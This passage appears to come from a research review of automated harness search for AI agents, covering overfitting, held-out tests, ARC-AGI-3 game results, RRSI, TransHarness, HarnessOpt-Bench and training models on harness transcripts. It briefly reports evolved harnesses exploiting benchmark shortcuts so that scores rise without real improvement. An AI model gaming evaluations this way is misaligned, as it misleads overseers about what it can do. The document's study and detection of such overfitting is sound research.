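A larger held-out test did find gains. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, accept that searches overfit, and their own search has a rule against it. The rule bans any edit that names a particular task, test or private function, and asks whether the edit would still help with a library the editor has never seen. They searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4, then tested on the other 450:

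| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% | 0 |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% | 20 |
| Rule against task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% | 2 |
| Rule plus the agent's own complaints about its harness | 66.0% | 55.8% | 12 |
| Full system | 66.0% | 60.4% | 5 |

AHE's held-out gain of 3.1 points is small enough that a test on 34 tasks could have missed it. The fourth row shows overfitting, with feedback from the agent raising the score on the search tasks by four points but lowering it on new tasks by 2.6. The full system recovered the loss by editing two groups of components separately and merging only the edits that seemed useful and general.

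Zhang and colleagues did not compare their harness with repeated attempts. They also switched off GPT-5.4's extended reasoning to isolate the effect of the harness, so some of the 8.8-point gain may come from checks a reasoning model would make unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also without extended reasoning, gained only 3.4 points on the held-out tasks from the same harness, though it started much higher.

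Ding and colleagues, in the study that found harnesses exploiting a quirk in a mathematics benchmark, also matched computation, but differently. Wang and colleagues ask whether the budget for a search would be better spent on more attempts. Ding and colleagues leave out the cost of the search and ask how well the starting harness would do with as much computation per task as the finished one. Their method splits a gain into three parts:

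- extra computation = score of the starting harness at matched computation − its ordinary score
- overfitting = score of the finished harness − its score with the detected shortcuts removed
- remainder = score of the finished harness without those shortcuts − score of the starting harness at matched computation

On CREATE, a benchmark that rewards producing many good and varied ideas, AHE raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 6.9 points. The starting harness gained 5.1 points when given as much computation as AHE, so about three quarters of the improvement came from making more model calls.

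That case was not typical. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, extra computation explained 14% of the gain on average and overfitting explained 54%. Much of this comes from two benchmarks with obvious shortcuts, where some evolved harnesses called the model less often than the originals or not at all. The remainder, which neither factor explained, was largest on SWE-bench Verified, but it is only an upper limit on real improvement. Ding and colleagues attributed two coding harnesses' gains of 8.3 and 12.5 points entirely to the remainder, yet both did worse than the starting harness on new tasks.

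People who build these searches have largely accepted the criticism about overfitting. According to Ding and colleagues, RRSI, a method from a September 2026 paper, restricts how a search proposes and selects edits so that they transfer better. The paper's co-authors include Yoonho Lee, the first author of Meta-Harness. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) acknowledges that gains often shrink or vanish on new tasks. Its search draws each batch of tasks from five benchmarks, so an edit has to work across all of them. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns from pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. It reports gains on several benchmarks using 300 recorded runs from other tasks.

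These replies are more about transfer than about the comparison with repeated attempts. *DarwinX* reports that each of two models solved three more of 41 held-out tasks with the evolved harness than with the original, and that Opus 4.8 reached 28. Each agent had one attempt per task, so the three extra successes could be luck.

### Games where editing the harness helped

Harness editing clearly beat repeated attempts when Wang and colleagues moved from command-line tasks to games. They ran harness scaling on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, starting from VISTA, the harness that stores every frame for the model to inspect. In the baseline, they disabled VISTA's note files, so the agent could revise its strategy during play but not its harness. One variant, which the paper calls memory evolution, restored the notes. Another also let the agent write skills (instructions it can reread), tools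 (programs it can run) and hooks (rules that fire automatically).

The scores below use ARC Prize's measure of efficiency relative to people. The number of levels finished is out of 183, the total across all 25 games.

| Harness | Opus 4.8 score | Opus 4.8 levels | GPT-5.6 Terra score | GPT-5.6 Terra levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 112 | 21.1 | 88 |
| Agent edits its memory | 59.3 | 136 | 25.9 | 114 |
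| Agent also writes skills and tools | 77.5 | 154 | 38.2 | 121 |

The total gains of 34 and 17 points are several times larger than the four-point standard deviation that Lehmann and Vahdati measured when they reran one harness on these games. With skills and tools, GPT-5.6 Terra gained 12 points but only seven levels, so it probably got much of that gain by finishing levels in fewer moves. Agents rarely wrote hooks. Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and Terra about 20, and each tool ran roughly ten times.

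One of Terra's tools solved a perception problem. In the game tr87, the player must set wheels so that each shows the right symbol, and rotated or mirrored symbols still count as matches. With memory alone, Terra misread the size of the symbols and could not compare them reliably, so it tried combinations one after another. Seven wheels with seven positions each have 823,543 combinations. Terra spent 1,320 moves on the second level without solving it and filled its notes with lists of failed combinations.

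When Terra could write tools, it wrote one that extracted each symbol as a five-by-five grid. A second tool turned each of the grid's eight rotations and reflections into a string of ones and zeros and kept the string that sorted first. Two symbols matched if and only if their strings were identical. A third tool used these strings to report which wheels were already correct. Terra then solved the second level in 32 moves and finished all six levels in 256 moves.

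Tools also let Opus 4.8 search with code instead of by hand. In lp85, a sliding puzzle with rotating rings of tiles, it wrote a program that searched through sequences of rotations. It solved the last level in 20 moves, compared with 133 for the version that could edit only its memory and 159 for the human baseline. The shorter solution did not raise the score, because ARC Prize caps the credit for efficiency and both versions already score 100% on the game by its formula.

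These runs had a budget of 2,000 moves per game. Neither the budget nor the score counts computation between moves, so an agent that writes and runs its own programs may use far more inference compute than the baseline. The baseline also couldn't analyse the picture with code, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of editing a harness from the benefit of being able to run code. Testing a fixed harness with a general code tool, like the one ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra, would help to separate them.

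EdgeBench has a stricter budget, because time spent editing the harness counts towards the agent's 12 hours and the agent is idle during edits. Wang and colleagues chose five of its games, including NetHack and a theme-park simulator, in which the agent writes a program that plays the game and then improves it. Harness scaling still raised the average score by 13.3% (about six points) with Opus 4.8 and 8.5% (about four points) with GPT-5.4. It scored higher in seven of the ten pairings of model and game. On NetHack, Opus's score rose from 44.3 to 61.3, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly.

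### Why games differ from command-line tasks

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. First, the games leave more room for improvement, since agents still fail many levels, whereas most of the remaining failures on Terminal-Bench may come from the model. Second, the games have unfamiliar rules that the agent has to learn as it plays, while a shell and a short prompt are already enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that a model can solve. Third, a game gives detailed feedback after every move or submission, while a Terminal-Bench test shows only whether the whole job passed.

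This explanation is plausible, and the tr87 case fits it well, because Terra could check its reading of the symbols against the game within a few moves. But the three factors change together between the benchmarks, along with how the experiments measure the budget, so we can't tell from the results which one matters. An experiment could separate them by giving agents partial scores on hard command-line tasks, or by hiding level-by-level progress in a game.

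The game experiments also differed from the Terminal-Bench ones in testing only harness scaling. On Terminal-Bench, the clear failure was harness evolution, which tries to build one harness for many tasks. Harness scaling did about as well as the other ways of using extra attempts. With ten rounds and the tests available, Opus 4.6 solved 90.5% of tasks with harness scaling and 89.6% with sequential refinement. The game results are evidence that an agent can adapt its harness to the task it is working on, and don't contradict the finding that a shared harness gained nothing on new tasks.

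The ARC-AGI-3 gain comes from adapting to a single game. Terra's tools for tr87 included programs named after individual levels, and a program that compares rotated symbols doesn't help in a maze. Within one game, gains can build on each other to a limited extent. Opus 4.8 wrote a series of increasingly capable solvers for lp85, and one solved the last level after earlier ones had solved easier levels. But each new game starts from the original harness, so the agent has to build its tools again.

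## Whether a model's harness revisions hold up on new tasks

If a model could improve its harness on a few games and keep the benefit on others, each round of work would leave it better prepared for the next task. Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models can do this without human help and found little average gain. Other groups report harness searches whose gains carry over, and those searches use much stricter rules for which edits to keep.

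### Harnesses that models built and revised alone

Lehmann and Vahdati used nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, ranging from small models such as GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Astra. Each combination made three independent runs, 27 in all:

1. Working in the coding harness OpenCode, the model wrote an ARC-AGI-3 harness from scratch. It had the rules and a program for calling the model, but no example of a game-playing harness, and it couldn't play the real games while it wrote.
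2. The experimenters' software checked that the harness could play two of the development games at all. The model had up to ten chances to repair a harness that failed.
3. The same model played five development games through its harness. It then received the code, the game records, the scores and the costs, and could change anything or leave the harness as it was.
4. The model repeated step 3 with the revised harness, which gave a second revision.

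Lehmann and Vahdati then ran all three versions on twenty other public games that were not used in the revisions. The table shows each version's average score on ARC Prize's efficiency measure.

| Version | Five development games | Twenty held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26.13 | 24.54 |
| After one revision | 31.59 | 25.87 |
| After two revisions | 34.55 | 27.34 |

Scores on the development games and the held-out games were almost equal at the start. Two revisions then added 8.42 points on the development games and 2.80 on the held-out games, so only a third of the apparent improvement carried over. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true gain could be zero or large. Fifteen runs ended higher on the held-out games than they began, and twelve ended lower.

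Scores in individual runs changed much more than the average. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort gained 33 points in one run and lost 15 and 11 in the other two. Lehmann and Vahdati replayed the first and last versions from the best and worst of these runs three more times and got average changes of +30.8 and −16.6, so luck during play doesn't explain the original gain and loss. In the best run, three development games had hit a limit of 100 decisions that the model set for itself. The second revision raised the limit and gave the harness a memory of completed levels and better descriptions of objects. In another run, Sol at a higher effort setting replaced its continuing conversation with separate calls and a short notebook. Its cost per game fell from $31 to $7, and its held-out score fell from 44 to 22. That revision changed several things at once, but losing the conversation history is a plausible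 cause of the lower score, because stored reasoning matters a lot on this benchmark.

The models changed at least 84 lines of code in each of the 54 revisions, with a median of 449, although the instructions allowed them to keep the existing harness. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated what would have happened if each run had used whichever of its three versions scored best on the development games. Under this rule, the held-out gain rises to 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68), nine runs keep the original harness, and the number of runs that end up worse falls from twelve to five. They thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test. Its 1.72-point advantage over always using the last version is also less stable than its advantage over always using the first.

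### Why the study could miss a modest gain

The 27 changes in held-out score had a standard deviation of 11.92, which gives the average a standard error of

11.92 / √27 ≈ 2.29.

At the usual 5% threshold, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gain if the true gain is about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.4 points here. If revisions add 2.80 points, a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in five. Lehmann and Vahdati calculate that detecting a 3-point gain would take 126 runs and about $85,000. They spent at least $18,000. Replaying each harness many times would help little, because most of the variation is between runs that built different harnesses.

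Three of the nine combinations (GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5) also scored close to zero throughout. Sonnet's development games usually ended without a single completed level, so its feedback contained little to learn from. Without these three, the average held-out gain is 4.82 points, but the interval still includes zero. The other models had room to improve. At the same effort setting, Opus 5's own harnesses averaged 40 on the twenty games after two revisions, while the human-steered Tycho scored 100 on the same games.

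Two rounds are very few for a search. A search normally tries many edits and discards most of them, but here every revision became the next starting point, so a bad one could be undone only if the model noticed and fixed it in the one round left. Five games are also a narrow sample. Leaving out a single development game cuts the gap between development and held-out gains from 5.62 points to 3.02. Results on the held-out games ranged from an average gain of 20 points on lp85 to a loss of 15 on sb26.

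More rounds would not necessarily have helped. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment that lets an agent update its harness repeatedly and measures saved versions on separate tasks. Its main experiments used 80 training tasks (command-line jobs and expert-level exam questions), 35 for tracking progress, 55 for the final test and 80 from other subjects. Lehmann and Vahdati report that one SEAGym schedule completed 39 of its 40 updates while success on the test tasks fell by 14.5 points. An update counts as complete when the method has changed the harness, whether or not the change helps.

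Zheng and colleagues also found that good intermediate versions sometimes collapsed later. Of the three methods in their main comparison, only AHE, which can rewrite the harness's code, improved on all of the tracking tasks, test tasks and other subjects. The researchers point out that this freedom is also risky, because one harmful code change can affect many unrelated tasks.

### How RRSI limits overfitting

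*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), short for "regularized recursive self-improvement", applies regularisation to harness searches. In machine learning, regularisation restricts how closely a system can fit its training data, so that it learns patterns rather than accidents. Lehmann and Vahdati say the searches ran for 20 to 40 rounds.

Some of the restrictions apply to the edits that the AI may propose. The number of separate edits allowed in round t of T is

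b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½ × (1 + cos(πt / T)),

rounded to a whole number. If the limits were five edits and one, a 20-round search would start with five, allow three at round 10 and end with one. Large early changes can discover new designs, while small later ones make it clear which edit caused a change in score. The AI also sees a record of every edit it has tried, including the failures. When progress stalls, it has to spend part of its allowance on parts of the harness it hasn't touched.

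Before any test, a second AI also rejects harness edits that mention particular tasks or answers. The system runs the unchanged harness several times to measure δ, how much scores vary by chance, and rejects any candidate that scores more than δ below the best so far. A candidate that uses more tokens must score higher to be accepted. The system flags for deletion any part of the harness that hasn't helped for several rounds.

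Xia and colleagues used 120 legal tasks to search for a better harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 both doing the tasks and editing the harness. They then tested the finished harness on 40 new legal tasks and three other benchmarks of office and professional work.

| Harness | Search tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
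| Search with no restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Restrictions on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Restrictions on survival only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| RRSI, with both | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted search gained the most on its own tasks and almost nothing on the other benchmarks, while RRSI gained less on its own tasks but more on the others. Their gains on the 40 new legal tasks were similar, at 2.0 points for the unrestricted search and 2.3 for RRSI. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark share its format and its grader, here another AI, so testing on them can miss some of the overfitting.

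RRSI's harness still used 55% more tokens than the starting one. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from extra inference compute, and none of these rows shows how the starting harness would score with the same number of tokens. Their other experiments make it less likely that the harness had only been tuned to score well with an AI grader. After a search on engineering design tasks, the harness gained 4.3 points on a second engineering benchmark, which is graded by simulations and automatic tests. A search on Terminal-Bench raised Opus 4.8's score there by 6.0 points and its score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.8, so less than a third of the gain carried over.

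### Two other ways to limit overfitting

Harness Compass gained 8.8 points on 450 held-out bug reports in five rounds. After each round, Zhang and colleagues have the agent review its failed attempts twice. In the first review, it doesn't know the result and identifies where the harness got in its way. In the second, it knows that it failed and must attribute the failure to the harness, its own reasoning, an unclear task or the environment. The system discards any complaint that the record of the attempt doesn't support, which keeps the search from writing rules for failures that the harness didn't cause.

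Harness Compass also restricts where an edit can go. A new ability, such as running tests, must be added as code. Advice must go in the prompt or the agent's memory, because code that applies advice automatically may run on the wrong tasks. The system makes the two kinds of edits in separate copies of the harness and merges them only if the better copy beats the current harness on the search tasks.

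TransHarness, by a different team, keeps the existing harness and adds interventions to it. Each intervention has a trigger, such as the agent being about to submit its work, and guidance for that moment. To write one, an AI compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. In one case, the first draft told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing AI noticed that a good solution might leave an unrelated failure alone, so the final version asks the agent to fix only the failures its own change caused and report the rest.

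The system then checks each intervention's trigger against records from other tasks. It discards the intervention if the trigger would have fired in both the successful and the failed attempt on at least 90% of those tasks, since such a trigger is hardly selective. It also discards the intervention if the trigger would have fired in only the successful attempt more often than in only the failed one. A separate AI reads the remaining interventions and rejects any that depend on the solution to the original task.

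Tianze Xia and colleagues compared TransHarness with three other methods, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in mini-SWE-agent. All four learned from the same 300 attempts at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The researchers tested them on DeepSWE v1.1, a different set of 113 coding tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Method | Score | Points gained from former failures | Points lost from former successes |
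|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 73.2% | | |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0 | 9.7 |

The methods rescued similar numbers of failed attempts and differed mainly in how many successes they spoiled. Some of both would happen without any edits, because results vary between runs. If p is the starting success rate, r the share of failures that the new harness rescues and q the share of successes that it spoils, the change in score is

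(1 − p) × r − p × q.

Starting from a success rate of p = 0.732, TransHarness fixed about 49% of failures and turned about 13% of successes into failures. If it had lost 18% of successes, the net gain would have been zero. At the same fix rate, an agent that started at 40% could lose up to 73% of its successes before its overall success rate fell, so edits that help a weak agent can easily harm a strong one. This is a further reason to expect smaller harness gains on better models.

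The effect depended on the size of the training set. Learning from 25 tasks lowered the score on DeepSWE by 3.2 points and learning from 50 lowered it by 2.4, while learning from 75 raised it by 1.2 and learning from all 100 raised it by 3.2. Lehmann and Vahdati's models revised their harnesses after seeing five games. Games and coding tasks aren't directly comparable, since one game has six to nine levels, but feedback from too few tasks may explain some of the losses in their study.

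The 3.2-point lead is 11 more successes in 339 attempts, and the team that designed TransHarness also ran the methods it was compared with. RRSI's own rules rejected all of its candidates, so in normal use it would have left the harness unchanged, but the team tested the best rejected candidate. The results across the team's twelve main tests, which covered six pairings of model and harness on two benchmarks, are more convincing. TransHarness raised the score in all of them, by 1.1 to 7.9 points and by 3.5 on average.

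Most of these transferred gains are about the size that Lehmann and Vahdati's study was too small to detect, so the results don't contradict each other. The transferred gains also don't show compounding. TransHarness derives all its interventions in a single pass from attempts in the original harness. RRSI's tests on other benchmarks compare the starting harness with the finished one. They show that something useful accumulated, but not whether later rounds added as much as early ones.

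### Whether better models build better harnesses

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) measures how well different models improve the same harness. The model being tested, called the optimizer, works in a coding harness and edits the harness of a second, fixed model. The benchmark covers question answering about documents (OfficeQA), web research (BrowseComp-Plus), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and GAIA. The first three start from simple working harnesses, while GAIA's starting harness doesn't work.

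The optimizer sees full results for a fifth of the tasks and only the average score for another two fifths. It can run each of these two sets at most four times over. It then chooses one version of the harness, and the remaining tasks, which it has never seen, decide its score. That score is the normalized gain,

g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the optimizer achieved. On OfficeQA, the fixed model scored 34.1% in the starting harness. An optimizer that raises this to 73% has a gain of (0.73 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341), or 0.59. The table gives the gains when every optimizer worked in OpenCode, averaged over two runs. Differences of less than about 0.05 are within the noise.

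| Optimizer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Opus 5 was clearly the best builder and Terra the weakest, with the other three too close to rank. But even Opus 5 mostly reproduced what existing harnesses offered. Its gains correspond to scores of 76% on OfficeQA, 72% on BrowseComp-Plus and 47% on GAIA, compared with 73%, 70% and 51% for the best of five ready-made harnesses using the same fixed models. On Terminal-Bench it reached 46%, well short of OpenCode's 61%.

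Optimizers in this benchmark sometimes kept the original harness, which no model did in Lehmann and Vahdati's study. One tried seven edits and then submitted the harness it had started with. The average score on a second set of tasks may have given it a reason to do so, though that score was usually optimistic. In most runs, the submitted harness scored lower on the final test than the optimizer's best score during its search. Optimizers that tried changing more parts of the harness tended to gain more. The optimizers almost never read the detailed records of failed attempts, and those that spent more of their time on evaluation output tended to gain less. This seems to conflict with Shah and Kathrotia's report that Meta-Harness's search stalled without full records. One possible reason for the difference is that the summaries for each task were enough to find the faults in such simple starting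 harnesses.

To see whether builders improve over time, Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive GPT releases and five Claude Opus releases on OfficeQA, keeping each company's coding harness fixed. The GPT gains rose at every step, from 0.03 to 0.49. The Opus gains ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 without a steady rise, possibly because the Opus models had little room left to improve: the best ready-made harness produced a gain of 0.60. The GPT trend comes from OfficeQA alone, and the last GPT model in the series, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained only 0.03 on BrowseComp-Plus in the same coding harness.

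The largest differences in Lehmann and Vahdati's study were also between models. After two revisions, GPT-6 Astra's harnesses averaged 94 on the held-out games, those of Opus 5 and Sol at their higher effort setting averaged 40 and 42, and Terra's averaged less than 1. Each model had both built its harness and played through it, so Lehmann and Vahdati also tested some models with harnesses that other models had built. Terra and Luna scored only 1 to 6 points more with Sol's harnesses than with their own, and Sol scored about 25 points less with Sonnet's harnesses than with its own.

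### What this implies for recursion

In HarnessOpt-Bench, changing the optimizer's model changed the gain by 0.142 on average, while changing the coding harness it worked in changed the gain by 0.079. If better harnesses helped models improve harnesses further, the effect would have to appear in the second figure. That figure is probably too high, because it averages the sizes of differences regardless of direction, and noise alone makes such an average greater than zero. Neither kind of coding harness was consistently better, with OpenCode ahead in 11 of the 20 pairings of model and job and the model maker's own harness ahead in 9.

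These results suggest that better models drive the feedback loop more than better harnesses do. A new model can be better at both building harnesses and doing the tasks, while a better harness helps the next round of harness building less, and less reliably. If so, the pace of progress would depend mostly on how quickly new models arrive.

The comparison is a limited test of this idea. Both coding harnesses were mature products, and neither had evolved to edit harnesses. The hyperagents experiments show that specialised improvements can matter when the starting point is poor. The size of the model effect also depends on which models are compared. Ursekar and colleagues included Terra, a weak builder, and leaving it out would shrink the gap between models. The coding harness also made a large difference in a few cases. On GAIA, Sol and Terra gained 0.18 and 0.13 more in Codex than in the best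 of the other harnesses, differences about as large as the effect of a typical change of model.

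## How harness gains enter the next model

In HarnessOpt-Bench, changing the model affected harness building more than changing the harness did. But harnesses now help produce new models. Developers train models on records of agents working in harnesses, and an AI system in a harness can also improve the training software. Through either route, a harness gain could outlast the harness that produced it.

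### From agent runs to new weights

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Post-training for a coding agent typically goes like this:

1. The model attempts many tasks in a harness, several times each. The harness saves a transcript of every attempt, with the model's reasoning and commands and the output of each tool.
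2. An automatic check, usually a set of hidden tests, scores the final result.
3. The training program adjusts the weights. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful transcripts. Reinforcement learning also makes it less likely to repeat what it wrote in the failures.
4. The updated model makes the next batch of attempts.

GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, compares attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt the weight

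A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

The update applies only to the tokens the model wrote, but the model wrote them in response to the harness's prompts and tool output. A model that trains with an editing tool therefore learns when and how to call it.

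### What developers have published

OpenAI's announcements mention this kind of training only briefly. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) quotes two of them. In May 2025, OpenAI said it had trained codex-1 with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. McAteer concludes that reinforcement learning had moved inside the harness, though "environment" could also mean just the computer on which the tasks run. The announcement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is clearer, because it describes the model as the first that OpenAI had natively trained to work across several context windows through compaction, which the harness organises.

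The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the Laguna models with reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use, so any change to that harness also changes the training conditions. Before that stage, the developers fine-tuned the models on 1.3 billion tokens of transcripts from other harnesses, including OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent.

Training in a single harness can make a model depend on it. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that did worse when a new harness arranged the conversation in a different order. Some had also come to rely on the training harness for cues about when to reflect or stop, and failed to plan without them. KAT-Coder's developers responded by training in many harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex.

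How well this remedy works is uncertain. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on transcripts from four harnesses. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate in those harnesses by an average of 0.48 or 0.77 points, depending on how the scores were grouped, and by almost nothing in a fifth harness it hadn't seen. The choice of harness mattered far more, with success rates of 2.1% in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands. But the model failed more than 90% of its tasks, which left few successes to learn from, and the training used only 183 tasks.

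### Harnesses as producers of training data

If transcripts become training data, a better harness might be valuable even after a new model makes it obsolete. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sakana AI and UC Berkeley, argues that developers should judge a harness partly by the transcripts it produces. A stronger harness gets a fixed model to do better work than it could alone, and the next model can learn from those transcripts.

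Their experiments cover only the first half of this loop, changing the harness but not the weights. The harness is a written plan that sets out the roles of a team of agents, the order of their work and the information they pass to each other. After each attempt at a task, an AI judge compares the result with the previous one. Another AI then revises the plan using the history of these verdicts.

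Lee and colleagues tested this on 30 machine-learning research tasks that a language model had written from job advertisements in finance, robotics and pharmaceuticals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, using a plan revised twice, beat the same model at maximum effort on 20 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort, also with two revisions, beat every higher setting of the same model, including a built-in mode that runs teams of agents. Each run cost 60% less than a run in that mode, not counting the earlier runs that produced the revisions. Sonnet's gains levelled off after two to four revisions and did not consistently close the gap to the stronger Opus 4.7.

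The judges compared the finished reports, figures and code, so the experiments don't measure whether the transcripts make good training data. The same criteria guided the revisions and the final verdicts, so the comparison may have favoured plans that suited the judges. Lee and colleagues leave training on the transcripts to future work.

In each round of *Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an AI diagnosed failed attempts and repaired the harness, and the model was then fine-tuned on its own successful transcripts from the repaired version. After two rounds, the average score of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on three mathematics competitions had risen by 20.4 points from a starting point that already included one round of harness repairs. However, the main comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on transcripts from the original harness, so ordinary fine-tuning might explain much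 more of the improvement than the repairs do.

### What the weights absorb

In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) separated the parts of a harness that a model absorbs from the parts it still needs. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,058 bug-fixing tasks, starting from mini-SWE-agent. A stronger model wrote advice for individual tasks, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, added tools and automatic reminders as training went on. The researchers removed the advice before testing but could keep the tools.

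Training with advice that explained why a repair strategy applied, without naming files or giving code, produced a model that averaged 38.3% on three benchmarks. Training without advice produced one that averaged 35.3%, even though it made twice as many training attempts. Hints that nearly gave away the answer raised success during training but lowered the later score to 32.7%. They let the model skip finding the faulty code, which it had to do alone in the test. They also left fewer tasks with a mixture of successes and failures, 39.0% compared with 46.5%, so GRPO had less to learn from.

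The tools were different. This table averages the scores on the three benchmarks for two models, both trained with the useful kind of advice:

| How the model trained | Tested in the plain harness | Tested with the new tools and reminders | Harness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the plain harness | 38.3% | 41.5% | 3.2 points |
| With the new tools and reminders | 39.1% | 44.9% | 5.7 points |

Training with the tools raised the model's score in the plain harness by less than one point, so the model learned very little that it could use without them. It did become better at using the tools, and the harness gain grew. Tang and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences between training runs could account for some of this. The model also has only 9 billion parameters, and larger models may need such tools less.

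A harness that helps a model solve more tasks isn't always better for training, so Tang and colleagues also counted how many attempts GRPO could learn from. They rejected one proposed reminder that raised the pass rate by 2.7% because it cut the share of usable attempts by 7.0%.

*CoTrace* (2026) adds that transcripts are most useful when they come from the harness the new model will run in. It alternated harness edits with training for the same 9B model and measured progress on 102 command-line tasks. Pooling 149 to 308 successful transcripts per round from many candidate harnesses produced no model update good enough to keep. Training on only 30 to 50 transcripts per round from the chosen harness added six solved tasks, and harness edits added four. The study also used these 102 tasks to choose which updates to keep, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. The trained models improved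 in the harness that generated their training data but got worse in others.

Training a weaker model on a stronger model's transcripts can help, but copying whole transcripts is risky. *Harness-Search* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 1,132 GPT-5.5 responses selected by a search harness, which raised the share of relevant information it found by 1.2 to 13.2 points on four benchmarks. Much of that gain may come from GPT-5.5's ability, since a stronger teacher would help in any harness. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) warns that imitating complete transcripts can break a weaker model's fit with a harness tuned for it. When the stronger model instead corrected particular steps in the weaker model's own attempts, the weaker model kept that fit, and the gains from the harness and training combined.

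### A harness that speeds up training

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses a harness to improve the software that trains models. An engineer supplies a working program and a function that scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It puts some of the best programs so far, with their scores, into a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose changes to the code.
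3. The scoring function runs each new program.
4. A database keeps programs that score well or differ usefully from the others, and supplies the examples for the next prompt.

Lee and colleagues place AlphaEvolve in the same family as Meta-Harness, since both keep a population of candidates and use scores to select which ones shape the next round. AlphaEvolve works on any program that can be scored automatically, and its developers applied it to a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a low-level routine that performs one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. In a separate search, it made a kernel for attention, another central operation in language models, up to 32.5% faster.

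A 1% saving is equivalent to 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01 times as much training compute. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, that is worth

365 × ln(1.01) / ln(4) ≈ 2.6 days

of progress. On the line that Davidson and colleagues drew for mathematics problems, where 200 times more compute added 20 points, it would add about 0.04 points. Doubling the effective compute would take 69 successive savings of the same size.

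Further work on the same kernel has a low ceiling. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the original total. Even making it infinitely fast would have saved only that 5%. The saving lasts because every later training run can use the faster kernel, but it raises efficiency only once. Faster growth would need a steady supply of such discoveries in different parts of the system.

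Time saved for engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. If engineers use that time to find further savings, the effect could be larger than 1%, though the announcement includes no estimate. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next took months.

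Since then, researchers have tried to use agents on whole training systems, not just single kernels. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes a harness for agents that build the software for training a model. Ordinary unit tests are not enough because a mistake may become visible only over an entire training run, so the agents must first reproduce reference results exactly, and only then make the software faster without harming training quality. Chen and colleagues also report that their system improved inference efficiency and repaired its own crashes during an autonomous run of more than 200 hours. Neither result is a measured speed-up of frontier training that can be compared with Gemini's 1%.

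### A loan or a higher base

When the next model absorbs a harness's gains, the harness may only have given users an ability some months before the model had it, with no lasting benefit. Alternatively, the next model may start from a higher base, to which a new harness could add as much again.

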